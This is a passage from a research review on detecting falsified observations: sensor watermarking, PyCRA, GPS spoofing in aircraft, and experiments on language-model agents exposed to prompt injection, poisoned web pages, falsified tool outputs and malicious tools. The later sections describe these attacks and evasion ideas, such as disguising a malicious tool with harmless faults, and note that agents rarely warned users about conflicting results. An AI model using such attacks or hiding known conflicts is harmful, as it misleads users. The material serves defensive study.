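If the reading is the position of a cutting tool, the 50 per cent watermark exposes a replay quickly but also makes the tool shake. Liu and colleagues set a limit on this loss of control quality and look for the watermark that is easiest to detect within it. The best one usually puts all the randomness into a single combination of the machine's inputs. A sensor that hardly responds to that combination would get little protection.

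The watermark also has to stay secret. An attacker who can read the commands could simulate a machine that responds to them, including the watermark, as in the mirrored attack on CartPole. The controller must therefore add the watermark at a point the attacker can't observe.

In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue for active methods of this kind because passive detection can fail against attackers who know the system's model and control some of its channels. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) offers some support from tests on a real system, where watermarking was the only one of four detectors that could detect one class of attacks.

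### Silencing the sensor's own signal

Some sensors, such as radar, emit a signal and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a test for such sensors. At random moments the sensor stops emitting for a few milliseconds. The object it measures only reflects, so the returning signal should fade. If some of the signal persists, someone else is emitting it.

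An attacker who notices the silence can switch off too, but no physical device stops instantly. In one of the paper's examples, the false signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear. The sensor's own signal took about 15 times as long to fade, which could have hidden the false one. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how the sensor's own signal will fade, and subtracts that prediction to reveal any signal from the attacker.

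Shoukry and colleagues built PyCRA for the wheel-speed sensors that anti-lock brakes rely on. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a false reading from one rear wheel had made the car skid off the road. They tested PyCRA on a toothed ring from a Mazda, mounted on an electric motor, with one coil as the sensor and another as the attacker. When PyCRA took 10,000 readings a second, it reliably detected attackers whose signal lingered for 500 to 700 microseconds. At 30,000 readings a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. The researchers surveyed commercial coils powerful enough for the attack and found them much slower than that. PyCRA's protection depends on this difference in speed, so faster attack hardware would weaken it.

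PyCRA can also recover the true speed. During an attack, the sensor picks up one frequency from the wheel and another from the attacker, and only the wheel's signal fades on schedule. Telling them apart takes longer than detecting the attack, and in most cases the false signal had to linger for 10 to 15 milliseconds.

The test takes little time and needs no second instrument, but it works only for sensors that emit a signal that can be switched off, which excludes ordinary cameras. Shoukry and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot reach the sensor's hardware or software and has not tampered with the wheel.

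### Watermarks that adapt

A fixed watermark disturbs the machine as much when there is no attack as it does during one. Engineers have tried adding the watermark only at scheduled times or when readings look odd. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to set the watermark's strength continuously, based on the machine's readings and the current belief that an attack is under way.

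On an emulator of an industrial machine-tool controller, they varied what the policy earned rewards for.

| Policy rewarded for | Watermark energy | Average steps before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | 0.0004 | 34 |
| Certainty about the attack | 0.66 | 0 |
| Energy, control quality and certainty | 0.005 | 1 |

The combined policy detected replays almost as fast as the policy optimised only for certainty, and used less than 1 per cent as much energy. On a physical stepper motor, the belief that an attack was under way reached certainty within five samples of the start of a replay.

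Watermarking is harder with images, because no simple formula predicts how a picture will change after a command. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how a compressed code of the image should change, much as a world model does. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that reached for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaced the live images with recorded ones.

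| Result | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected after they began, with no earlier alarm | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms in runs without an attack | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The median detection time was 1.23 seconds. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the person in 20 of 30 attacked runs when it carried on regardless, but never when it stopped after a sustained alarm. To stop safely, it used readings of its own joints and movement, which the researchers assumed the attacker could not alter.

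The false alarms are a serious drawback. At these rates, if one run in a hundred were under attack, about 95 per cent of the alarms would be false. That may be acceptable for an arm that only pauses in response to an alarm, but it would not be for many other machines.

### A controller that probes when it is unsure

Watermarking exposes readings that do not respond to the secret numbers. If an attacker instead adds a constant to the live readings, they still respond correctly, and only the size of the added amount might give the attack away. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, by Axel Andersson and György Dán, describes a controller for this kind of attack. At each step, it does the following:

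1. It combines the readings of all the sensors it trusts into one estimate of the machine's state. An anomaly detector raises an alert for each part of the estimate that differs too much from what the controller predicted.
2. A Bayesian network, which is a map of what influences what with a probability attached to each link, turns the alerts into a belief about each sensor.
3. If its belief that a sensor is under attack lies within a middle range, the controller replaces its normal command with a probe.
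4. After a probe, it compares the next reading with two predictions, one made with the suspect sensor and one without it, and revises its belief.
5. It drops any sensor it distrusts and recalculates its recent estimates without it.

The test system is a CartPole with three sensors. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and velocity, a camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures acceleration and the pole's angular velocity. The position estimate therefore depends on the encoder and the camera, and the velocity estimate on the encoder and the motion sensor. The network treats an estimate as compromised if any sensor it depends on is under attack.

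Suppose each sensor has a 10 per cent chance of being under attack. The detector misses 30 per cent of compromised estimates and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound ones. Using only the alerts for position and velocity, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| Alerts | Encoder attacked | Camera attacked | Motion sensor attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Position only | 19% | 51% | 5% |

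Position and velocity alerts together point to the encoder, because only the encoder could cause both. A position alert alone points to the camera, since an attacked encoder would probably have triggered the velocity alert too. Even then, the chance that the camera is under attack is only about even, and a probe could help in such cases.

These calculations assume that attacks on different sensors are independent. Andersson and Dán justify this by arguing that a powerful attacker could target any sensor. But an attacker who routinely targets the camera and the motion sensor together could produce the same two alerts as an attack on the encoder, and the controller would wrongly identify the encoder as the compromised sensor.

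### Choosing the probe

To design a probe, the controller works out two estimates of the current state. The estimate x₀ uses all the sensors, and x₁ leaves out the suspect one. The controller obtains x₁ by going back over a stored stretch of recent readings. In the model, a push u takes the system from state x to f(x) + g(x)u, apart from noise. Here f(x) is what would happen without a push, and g(x) is how strongly the system responds to one. When the controller estimates every part of the state directly, as in this test, the gap between the two predictions is

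[f(x₀) − f(x₁)] + [g(x₀) − g(x₁)] × u

The controller picks the push that maximises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions of the next reading. If both predictions are about equally uncertain, the divergence is half the squared gap between their means, divided by the variance. Suppose the gap is 1 unit without a push, and each unit of push adds 0.2 to it. A push of 10 widens the gap to 3 units, so the next reading provides nine times as much evidence as it would without a push. A push of 10 in the opposite direction changes the gap from 1 to −1, so the reading provides no more evidence than it would without a push.

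This works only if the system's response depends on its state. If g(x) is the same everywhere, the second bracket is zero and every push moves both predictions by the same amount. For example, a push changes the speed of a cart on a level track by the same amount wherever the cart is, so pushing it cannot show which of two position readings is right. A pole responds differently when it leans than when it is upright, so a push on the cart can help distinguish between two estimates of the pole's angle.

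The two estimates must also differ for a probe to be useful. Just after an attack begins, a probe reveals little because the false readings have hardly affected x₀. A probe is most informative once the attack has somewhat distorted the controller's estimate.

A probe can be dangerous, so the controller considers only pushes that are within the motor's limits and keep the predicted next state safe under both estimates, since either one could be right. But if two sensors are under attack, leaving out one of them may still give a false x₁, and a push that appears safe under both estimates could then be unsafe.

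The middle range for probing is an approximation, which Andersson and Dán justify with the theorems about a cheap and an expensive sensor. They set the range's limits by automated search. In one version, the simulated attacker started and stopped at random, with attacks averaging half a second, and the resulting controller probed when its belief was between 0.5 and 0.59.

In another version, the search ran on data without attacks and produced a range so narrow that the controller never probed. Without an attacker, a probe can only disturb the pole, so a designer who tunes a defence on such data will tend to switch it off. The result still gave the experiment a passive version of the same controller for comparison.

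### Results on the cart and pole

Andersson and Dán ran each method 50 times in each of four attack scenarios, and counted a run as a failure if the pole fell past horizontal. In two scenarios, the attacker targeted only the encoder, for half a second in one and for longer in the other. In the third, attacks on the encoder and the motion sensor overlapped for two seconds. In the fourth, the attacker moved from the encoder to the motion sensor and then to the camera. Every attack added fixed amounts to the readings.

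The researchers compared their controller with five alternatives: no defence, three filters that give less weight to suspicious readings, and a method that ignores all sensors after an alarm and relies on its own predictions. They tuned the filters separately for each scenario and gave the prediction method the time the attack ended. Even so, all five failed in every run of the longer attacks, because their predictions drifted further from the truth the longer they went without usable readings. The new controller could keep using the sensors it still classed as reliable, and both of its versions failed much less often.

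The probing version failed less often than the passive one, mainly when the attacker targeted more than one sensor. In the overlapping scenario, the attack on the encoder ended a second before the attack on the motion sensor did. The passive version continued to classify the encoder as suspect, because alerts caused by one sensor can look like alerts caused by the other. Probing cleared the encoder sooner, so part of its benefit here came from restoring a good sensor.

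The attacker in these tests followed a script and did not respond to probes. It could not alter the control signal or the controller's software. An attacker who knew the range could try to avoid probes by keeping the controller's belief below 0.5, much as the deceiver at the checkpoint kept the planner's suspicion low. The tests were simulations, and Andersson and Dán suggest using real aerial and ground vehicles next.

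### False satellite positions in aircraft

Aircraft crews face perturbed observations every day. A transmitter on the ground can jam the weak signals from navigation satellites by drowning them out, or spoof them by broadcasting false signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position or time. Hunt (2026) writes in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that interference became a problem for aircraft and ships after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

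OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, citing The Telegraph, reports that 27 flights were spoofed on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Counts over longer periods vary widely with the method. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024. A separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights were spoofed in one month.

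OBOZ.UA reports that most of this interference is a by-product of military defence against drones. The crews therefore rarely face someone who watches their checks and adapts to them.

They have several independent sources to consult. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* describes the main ones:

- Inertial systems measure the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation, and work out how far it has moved from a known starting point.
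- Radio beacons on the ground give its direction and distance from fixed stations.
- Air traffic controllers follow it with their own surveillance equipment and can tell the crew which way to fly.

The US Department of the Interior (2026) tells pilots who suspect interference to cross-check their position against such sources and what they can see outside, and to ask controllers for help.

These checks take up the crew's attention. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists heavier workload, fatigue, mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference. False positions also trigger warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hunt quotes a pilot who says crews sometimes have to silence these warnings, which leaves them without a real safeguard. The president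 of an international pilots' federation fears that pilots will stop trusting the warnings.

The independent sources can also be less precise. In WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026), a former airline pilot explains that an aircraft using conventional navigation may drift outside the narrow margins of a satellite-guided approach.

The article describes a crash that killed four people in New Mexico in May 2026, during military jamming that pilots had been warned about. When the crew reported problems, the controller gave them headings towards a ground-based landing system and had the military stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually. The controller allowed the jamming to resume, and shortly afterwards the aircraft hit a mountain. Investigators have not determined the cause. The crew was using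 other sources of information, so the crash cannot be attributed simply to a missing cross-check.

Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) describes a similarly unclear case, the Azerbaijan Airlines crash that killed 38 people in December 2024. Interference kept the crew from landing at their planned destination but was not the primary cause of the crash. Such records show that crews use cross-checks, but not how often the checks prevent harm, because a successful check usually leaves no accident to investigate and nobody has data on comparable flights whose crews did not check.

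### When the backup has already absorbed the false signal

An inertial system can work without an outside signal, but its small errors add up, and satellite positions normally correct them. If the satellite position is false, the correction can spread the error to the inertial backup. Slides that Boeing (2026) presented to the aviation agency show that a satellite receiver's output feeds the inertial system, the autopilot, the flight-management computer, the displays and the transponder that reports the aircraft's position to others.

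techntrek's *Space Tech* (2026), a blog post about the FAA's guide, explains that an inertial system can absorb a false position during flight or while it is being set up. It may then go on reporting the wrong place after the true satellite signal returns. A blog is weak evidence for a technical claim, but better sources point the same way. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* also notes that the effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. The aircraft maker Bombardier has issued notices about spoofing that causes an incorrect position in the flight-management computer, as Bombardier's *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide* records.

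A crew that compares the satellite position with a contaminated inertial position may find that the two agree even though both are wrong. A radio beacon or a controller's radar would be a better check, because neither relies on the aircraft's satellite receiver.

Some pilots disconnect clocks and navigation systems from the satellite receiver by hand, but this can protect a backup only if they do it before the false data reaches it. Experts cited by Mondo recommend resetting all systems after every affected flight so that the next crew does not start with a corrupted position.

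## Experiments with language-model agents that verify what their tools return

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to call and what to do with the results. Its observations are web pages, tool outputs and messages, and outsiders write much of this text. To check an observation, the agent can call a second tool, look up a primary record such as a company's own accounts, run a test or ask the user.

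An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore the user's request, or supply false data that leads the agent to the wrong conclusion. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that defences designed to detect hidden commands are ineffective against false data, and that agents should check claims against outside evidence and assess their sources. False data is more like a perturbed observation than a hidden instruction is, because the agent still pursues its user's goal but has false beliefs about the world.

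In March 2026, the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker and published fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations, as Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*.

### How often agents check

Bi and colleagues gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and a private copy of part of the web, with about 72,000 real pages and 770 false ones promoting invented brands. The false pages came in three versions, each supporting the same claims more convincingly than the last. The researchers counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that did not come from the attacker. In half the runs, they prompted the agent to be cautious.

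The table covers runs in which the agent saw an invented brand. The first two columns of figures are averages over the ten agents.

| Support for the false claim | Brand recommended, ordinary prompt | Brand recommended, cautious prompt | Agent checked, ordinary prompt | Agent checked, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 43% | 29% | about 2% | 17% |
| Claim placed in a guide or review | 48% | 36% | about 2% | 17% |
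| Fake ratings, certificates and reports | 51% | 39% | about 2% | 17% |

Agents almost never checked unless the prompt encouraged it. Encouragement raised the share of runs with a check by only about 15 percentage points, so some of the improvement probably came from general caution. Agents checked equally often in all three versions but recommended the brand more often when the evidence for it looked stronger, which suggests that fake corroboration made their checks less effective.

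The cautious prompt raised the average number of searches and page visits from 8.8 to 10.6 per question. It also increased the amount of text the models processed by 24.5 per cent. A check needs only one search and one page visit, so most of the extra searches and visits were probably not part of an independent check. All ten agents' answers became slightly less useful, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2.

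Agents sometimes check again when a result seems wrong, but they often go back to the same source. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, falsified the results of three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. The first two columns of the table show averages across 14 models, and the last two across six of those models.

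| Tool | False result adopted | False result adopted when the model knew the answer | Adopted, ordinary prompt (six models) | Adopted, told to verify conflicts (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68% | 56% | 75% | 70% |
| Document summaries | 40% | 27% | 39% | 35% |
| Code execution | 36% | 34% | 40% | 30% |

The problem also occurred in larger models. In a smaller test, four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false search results.

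Nearly every model ran more code when the results were false. Rerunning the same code could not reveal the error, because the researchers multiplied every number printed during a problem by the same factor. An agent could have detected this by printing a number it already knew, such as 1.

Many agents noticed the problem but did not act on it. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the code runs that ended with the false number, and in most of these runs they also mentioned the correct value. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2 per cent of answers that adopted a false result warned the user.

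The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy when the tools returned genuine results. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge worked slightly better against false search results, reducing their adoption to 68 per cent, but it lowered accuracy with genuine search results from 94 to 91 per cent. In tasks that combined code execution with one of the other tools, falsifying the results of both reduced average accuracy from more than 98 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent.

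### Testing a suspect tool

An agent that meets an unfamiliar tool can try it out before relying on it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,970 such episodes from existing agent tasks in *Trust No Tool*. The malicious version of a tool has the same interface as the honest one and gives plausible replies during the trial. It does harm only if the agent's final call contains a particular combination of settings, such as an export with the safety checks turned off. Depending on the episode, the tool may widen the scope of the action, redirect it to another recipient, bypass an audit, add a hidden side effect, reuse old data or alter the data's structure. Each harmful episode has a safe counterpart with the safeguards restored.

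Before the final call, the agent makes three fixed test calls:

1. It makes an ordinary request to see how the tool normally responds.
2. It checks that the tool returns the right object and that the object's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, is consistent.
3. It makes a trial request in a sandbox, where mistakes do no harm, or asks about a hypothetical case, and looks for inconsistent replies.

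All three calls go to the suspect tool, so none of them returns data from a clean source. They are more like the tests engineers run on a suspect sensor than readings from a second instrument.

The defence, VISTA-Guard, summarises the test results as counts of warnings, mismatches and other anomalies. A language model trained on labelled episodes reads this summary together with the settings of the proposed final call, and estimates the risk. The agent then either makes the call or refuses. Yan and colleagues trained six language models to estimate this risk and compared them with other methods.

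| Method | Harmful calls blocked | Honest calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard with Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 11.6% |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 95.4% | 18.8% |
| VISTA-Guard with CWM-32B | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| Simple word-based classifier, same input | 90.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, without special training | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Three existing safeguards | 0% | 0% |
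| VISTA-Guard on unfamiliar kinds of tool | 97.6% | 25.5% |

The existing safeguards let every call through because they look for calls that are dangerous in themselves. On unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard still blocked nearly all harmful calls but refused a quarter of the harmless ones. If one in a hundred calls to such tools were harmful, about 96 per cent of VISTA-Guard's refusals would be mistakes.

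The test results helped the Llama model avoid refusing honest calls. A version that saw only the final call's settings refused 89 per cent of them, compared with 18.8 per cent for the full version, while both blocked about 95 per cent of harmful calls. But some of the success may depend on how the researchers built the benchmark. A simpler classifier relied mainly on the number of settings in the final call and their total length, which suggests that harmful and safe calls also differ in superficial ways.

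In the training data, warnings and mismatched objects tended to be signs of an honest tool, because honest tools sometimes fail and the malicious ones showed fewer faults. An attacker who knew this could make a malicious tool look honest by adding a few harmless faults.

Yan and colleagues measured testing effort only in calls, not in time or money. They varied the number of test calls for an untrained GPT-5.4 judge, which received only the test results from 170 episodes with unfamiliar tools. The six-call rates below are calculated from the paper's two summary scores.

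| Test calls | Harmful calls blocked | Honest calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 56% | 29% |
| 6 | about 89% | about 27% |

One or two tests would therefore have been wasted on this judge. Each experiment fixed the number of calls, so no agent had to decide whether another test was worth running.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the harmful final calls to make them less conspicuous. An early version of VISTA-Guard then missed 8 of 46 harmful calls, up from 2 before the rewriting. A later version caught more of the rewritten calls than of the originals, perhaps because rewriting left recognisable traces. The tool's replies to the test calls stayed the same, so the experiment does not show what happens when an attacker adapts to the tests.

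### Judging information by its source

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a defence that screens each tool response before the agent reads it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. Restaurants write their own descriptive tags, but the platform sets the ratings. One restaurant uses its tags to claim a rating of 4.9, and the agent orders from it. A safeguard that reviews only the order does not detect the problem, because the order appears to match the user's request.

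PIPES divides the response into parts by author. A language model then checks whether each part contains the kind of information expected there, and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. The tags fail both tests, so PIPES removes them. For emails and web pages, the expected information depends on why the agent opened them. If the agent is looking for a login code from GitHub, for example, a message from someone else offering different information is suspect.

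PIPES is a passive defence because it uses an extra model call to screen information that has already arrived and never gathers anything new. A designer could have it trigger a check by requesting human approval when it finds a suspicious part, but in the experiments it only removed such parts.

The researchers tested PIPES against an adaptive attacker, a language model that had up to ten attempts at each of 195 attacks. After each failure, the attacker saw the agent's reasoning and PIPES's verdicts, then revised its text.

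| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, PIPES | Score on honest tasks, no defence | Score on honest tasks, PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 86.5% |

This is a much more demanding test of adaptation than the one in *Trust No Tool*. Still, the attacker could alter only one part of one response, and the same model, Gemma 4 31B, served as both attacker and screen, so a stronger attacker might do better. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a restaurant falsely describes a dish it serves and nothing in the response contradicts it, the description can pass. Catching the error would require information from another source.

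### Comparing tools with an independent source

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested an independent source of this kind. Four detection programs labelled records of network traffic, and a language model decided whether each record showed an attack and, if so, what type. Zhang corrupted up to three of the programs so that they reported the same wrong label. The independent source compared the raw traffic with known examples, and the corrupted programs could not influence it.

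The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the same programs stayed corrupted across many records. The fixed rule uses the check to decide between the two most likely labels.

| Corrupted programs | Qwen2.5-7B without the check | Check counted as a fifth vote | Fixed rule using the check | Qwen2.5-7B using the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
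| 2 | 29% | 86% | 100% | 91% |
| 3 | 7% | 53% | 83% | 87% |

The system skipped the language model when the vote and the check agreed and the programs conflicted little. It called the model for 0.7 per cent of records when all the programs were honest, 54 per cent when one was corrupted and every record when two or more were. These calls took 3.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2.3 without the check's results. The check itself ran on every record, so the system never had to decide whether a clean reading was worth obtaining. The check was also right every time in this test, so following it alone would have beaten every method in the table.

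When Zhang corrupted 5 to 30 per cent of the known examples, the check's accuracy fell to between 90 and 59 per cent. With at most one corrupted program, the system's accuracy fell to about the same level as the check's, even when all four programs were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98 per cent or more. With two or more corrupted programs, the system still did better than the vote. The best use of a second source therefore depends on whether it or the original sources are more likely to be wrong, which an agent may not know.

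A language model can also misread a clean source, so accurate information was not enough, as in the CartPole experiment. In an earlier version of the system, the models adopted the false label 307 times when the check pointed to the right one, a mistake the fixed rule never made. In 88 per cent of these cases, the models cited the check in their explanations as support for the wrong label.

A Llama model without the check also had difficulty when uncorrupted programs disagreed. It referred 63 per cent of 300 such records to a human analyst, although a vote weighted by each program's reliability was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The false labels in these tests followed a fixed rule, so no attacker adapted to the check.

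### When a second source repeats the first

An agent that finds the same claim on a second website may have found only a copy. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles published between 2017 and 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were outside the sample.

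Suppose an agent considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and a report of it is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80 per cent. Two more independent reports raise it to 98 per cent, but two copies of the first should leave it at 80.

Metales and colleagues tested how language models deal with copies by showing them false claims about invented people. The table gives the percentage of these claims that each model accepted.

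| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source | Three differently worded reports | Differently worded reports, labelled as rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the label on exact copies but accepted every unlabelled claim that came in three different wordings. These models are small or older, so the results may not apply to all current ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models it covers strongly discount exact repetitions, but warns that several agents that share a model, document collection or tool may provide little independent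 information.

A program can remove copied reports before the model sees them. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of the false claims without this filter. When it saw only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9 per cent of false claims spread through exact copies, 14 per cent of those spread through rewrites, and 34 per cent when the rewrites also contained invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

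Rewritten articles are hard to detect. A detector based on similar wording caught 92 per cent of lightly edited copies but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second detector, which looked for new names in the later article, caught most of the language models' rewrites but only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had based on another report. Neither method deals with websites that agree on a lie and each write their own story.

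Labelling sources can also make a model too sceptical. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes that statements about where documents come from can slightly weaken the documents' influence on the model, even when they are distinct.

Adding agents does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed still accepted rumours more than half the time when they decided by majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did not bring acceptance below half either. The agents' agreement looked like independent confirmation, but they had all relied on the same evidence.

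### Exposure through extra searching

A check on the open web can lead the agent to more false pages. *SafeSearch* (2025) used a language model to assess 8,933 websites from search results and flagged 4.3 per cent as probable content farms, which publish low-value articles to attract search traffic. If each site independently had a 4.3 per cent chance of being a content farm, an agent that opened ten sites would have a 36 per cent chance of meeting at least one, and an agent that opened twenty would have a 58 per cent chance. Content farms are not necessarily hostile, but the same study describes an agent that became more willing to accept risky treatments after searching, often because it had found unreliable sources such as personal blogs.

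In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted a false claim 88 per cent of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98 per cent of the time when five or more were.

More searching can still help on balance. Bi and colleagues compared two agents that could search repeatedly with versions that searched once, received the full text of the top pages and then had to answer. Both agents recommended invented brands less often when they could keep searching. This held even for questions where both versions had seen the false pages, so the benefit did not come only from avoiding them. But the agents did not consistently get better at recognising bad evidence, and their answers were often no more useful, or slightly less useful.

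These results do not show how the danger grows with each search on the real web, because researchers usually avoid publishing false pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), for example, inserted misleading documents into private collections, so the experimental design determined how much false content was available. An agent can reduce its exposure by going directly to a primary record it has reason to trust, rather than searching more widely for pages that agree.

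### A rule for when to ask

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) offers a general rule for deciding whether to ask a question, retrieve a document or call a tool. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to reduce its uncertainty. The rule is again the value-of-information threshold: the agent should ask when it expects the answer to reduce its loss by more than asking adds to it. A simpler version counts the expected reduction in uncertainty instead of loss, but that can lead the agent to seek facts that would not change its action.

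Dutta and colleagues found that seven models playing a version of Twenty Questions asked more questions than the best possible strategy would. In another experiment, an agent wrote product descriptions in a style that the user had not specified. Asking up to two well-chosen questions raised the share of descriptions that met the checked requirements from 4 to 38 per cent. It also raised the average number of tokens used (the units of text that models process) from about 112 to 219.

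In the question game, the agents had no tools and all the answers were truthful. The researchers say they did not test attacks or defences, so the rule remains untested against deception.

In principle, the rule could allow for false answers. A truthful answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If the answer is wrong at random 20 per cent of the time, it provides only 0.28 bits, which is too little if a question must provide at least half a bit to be worth asking. An agent that assumes every answer is truthful will therefore ask an unreliable source too often and trust its replies too much.
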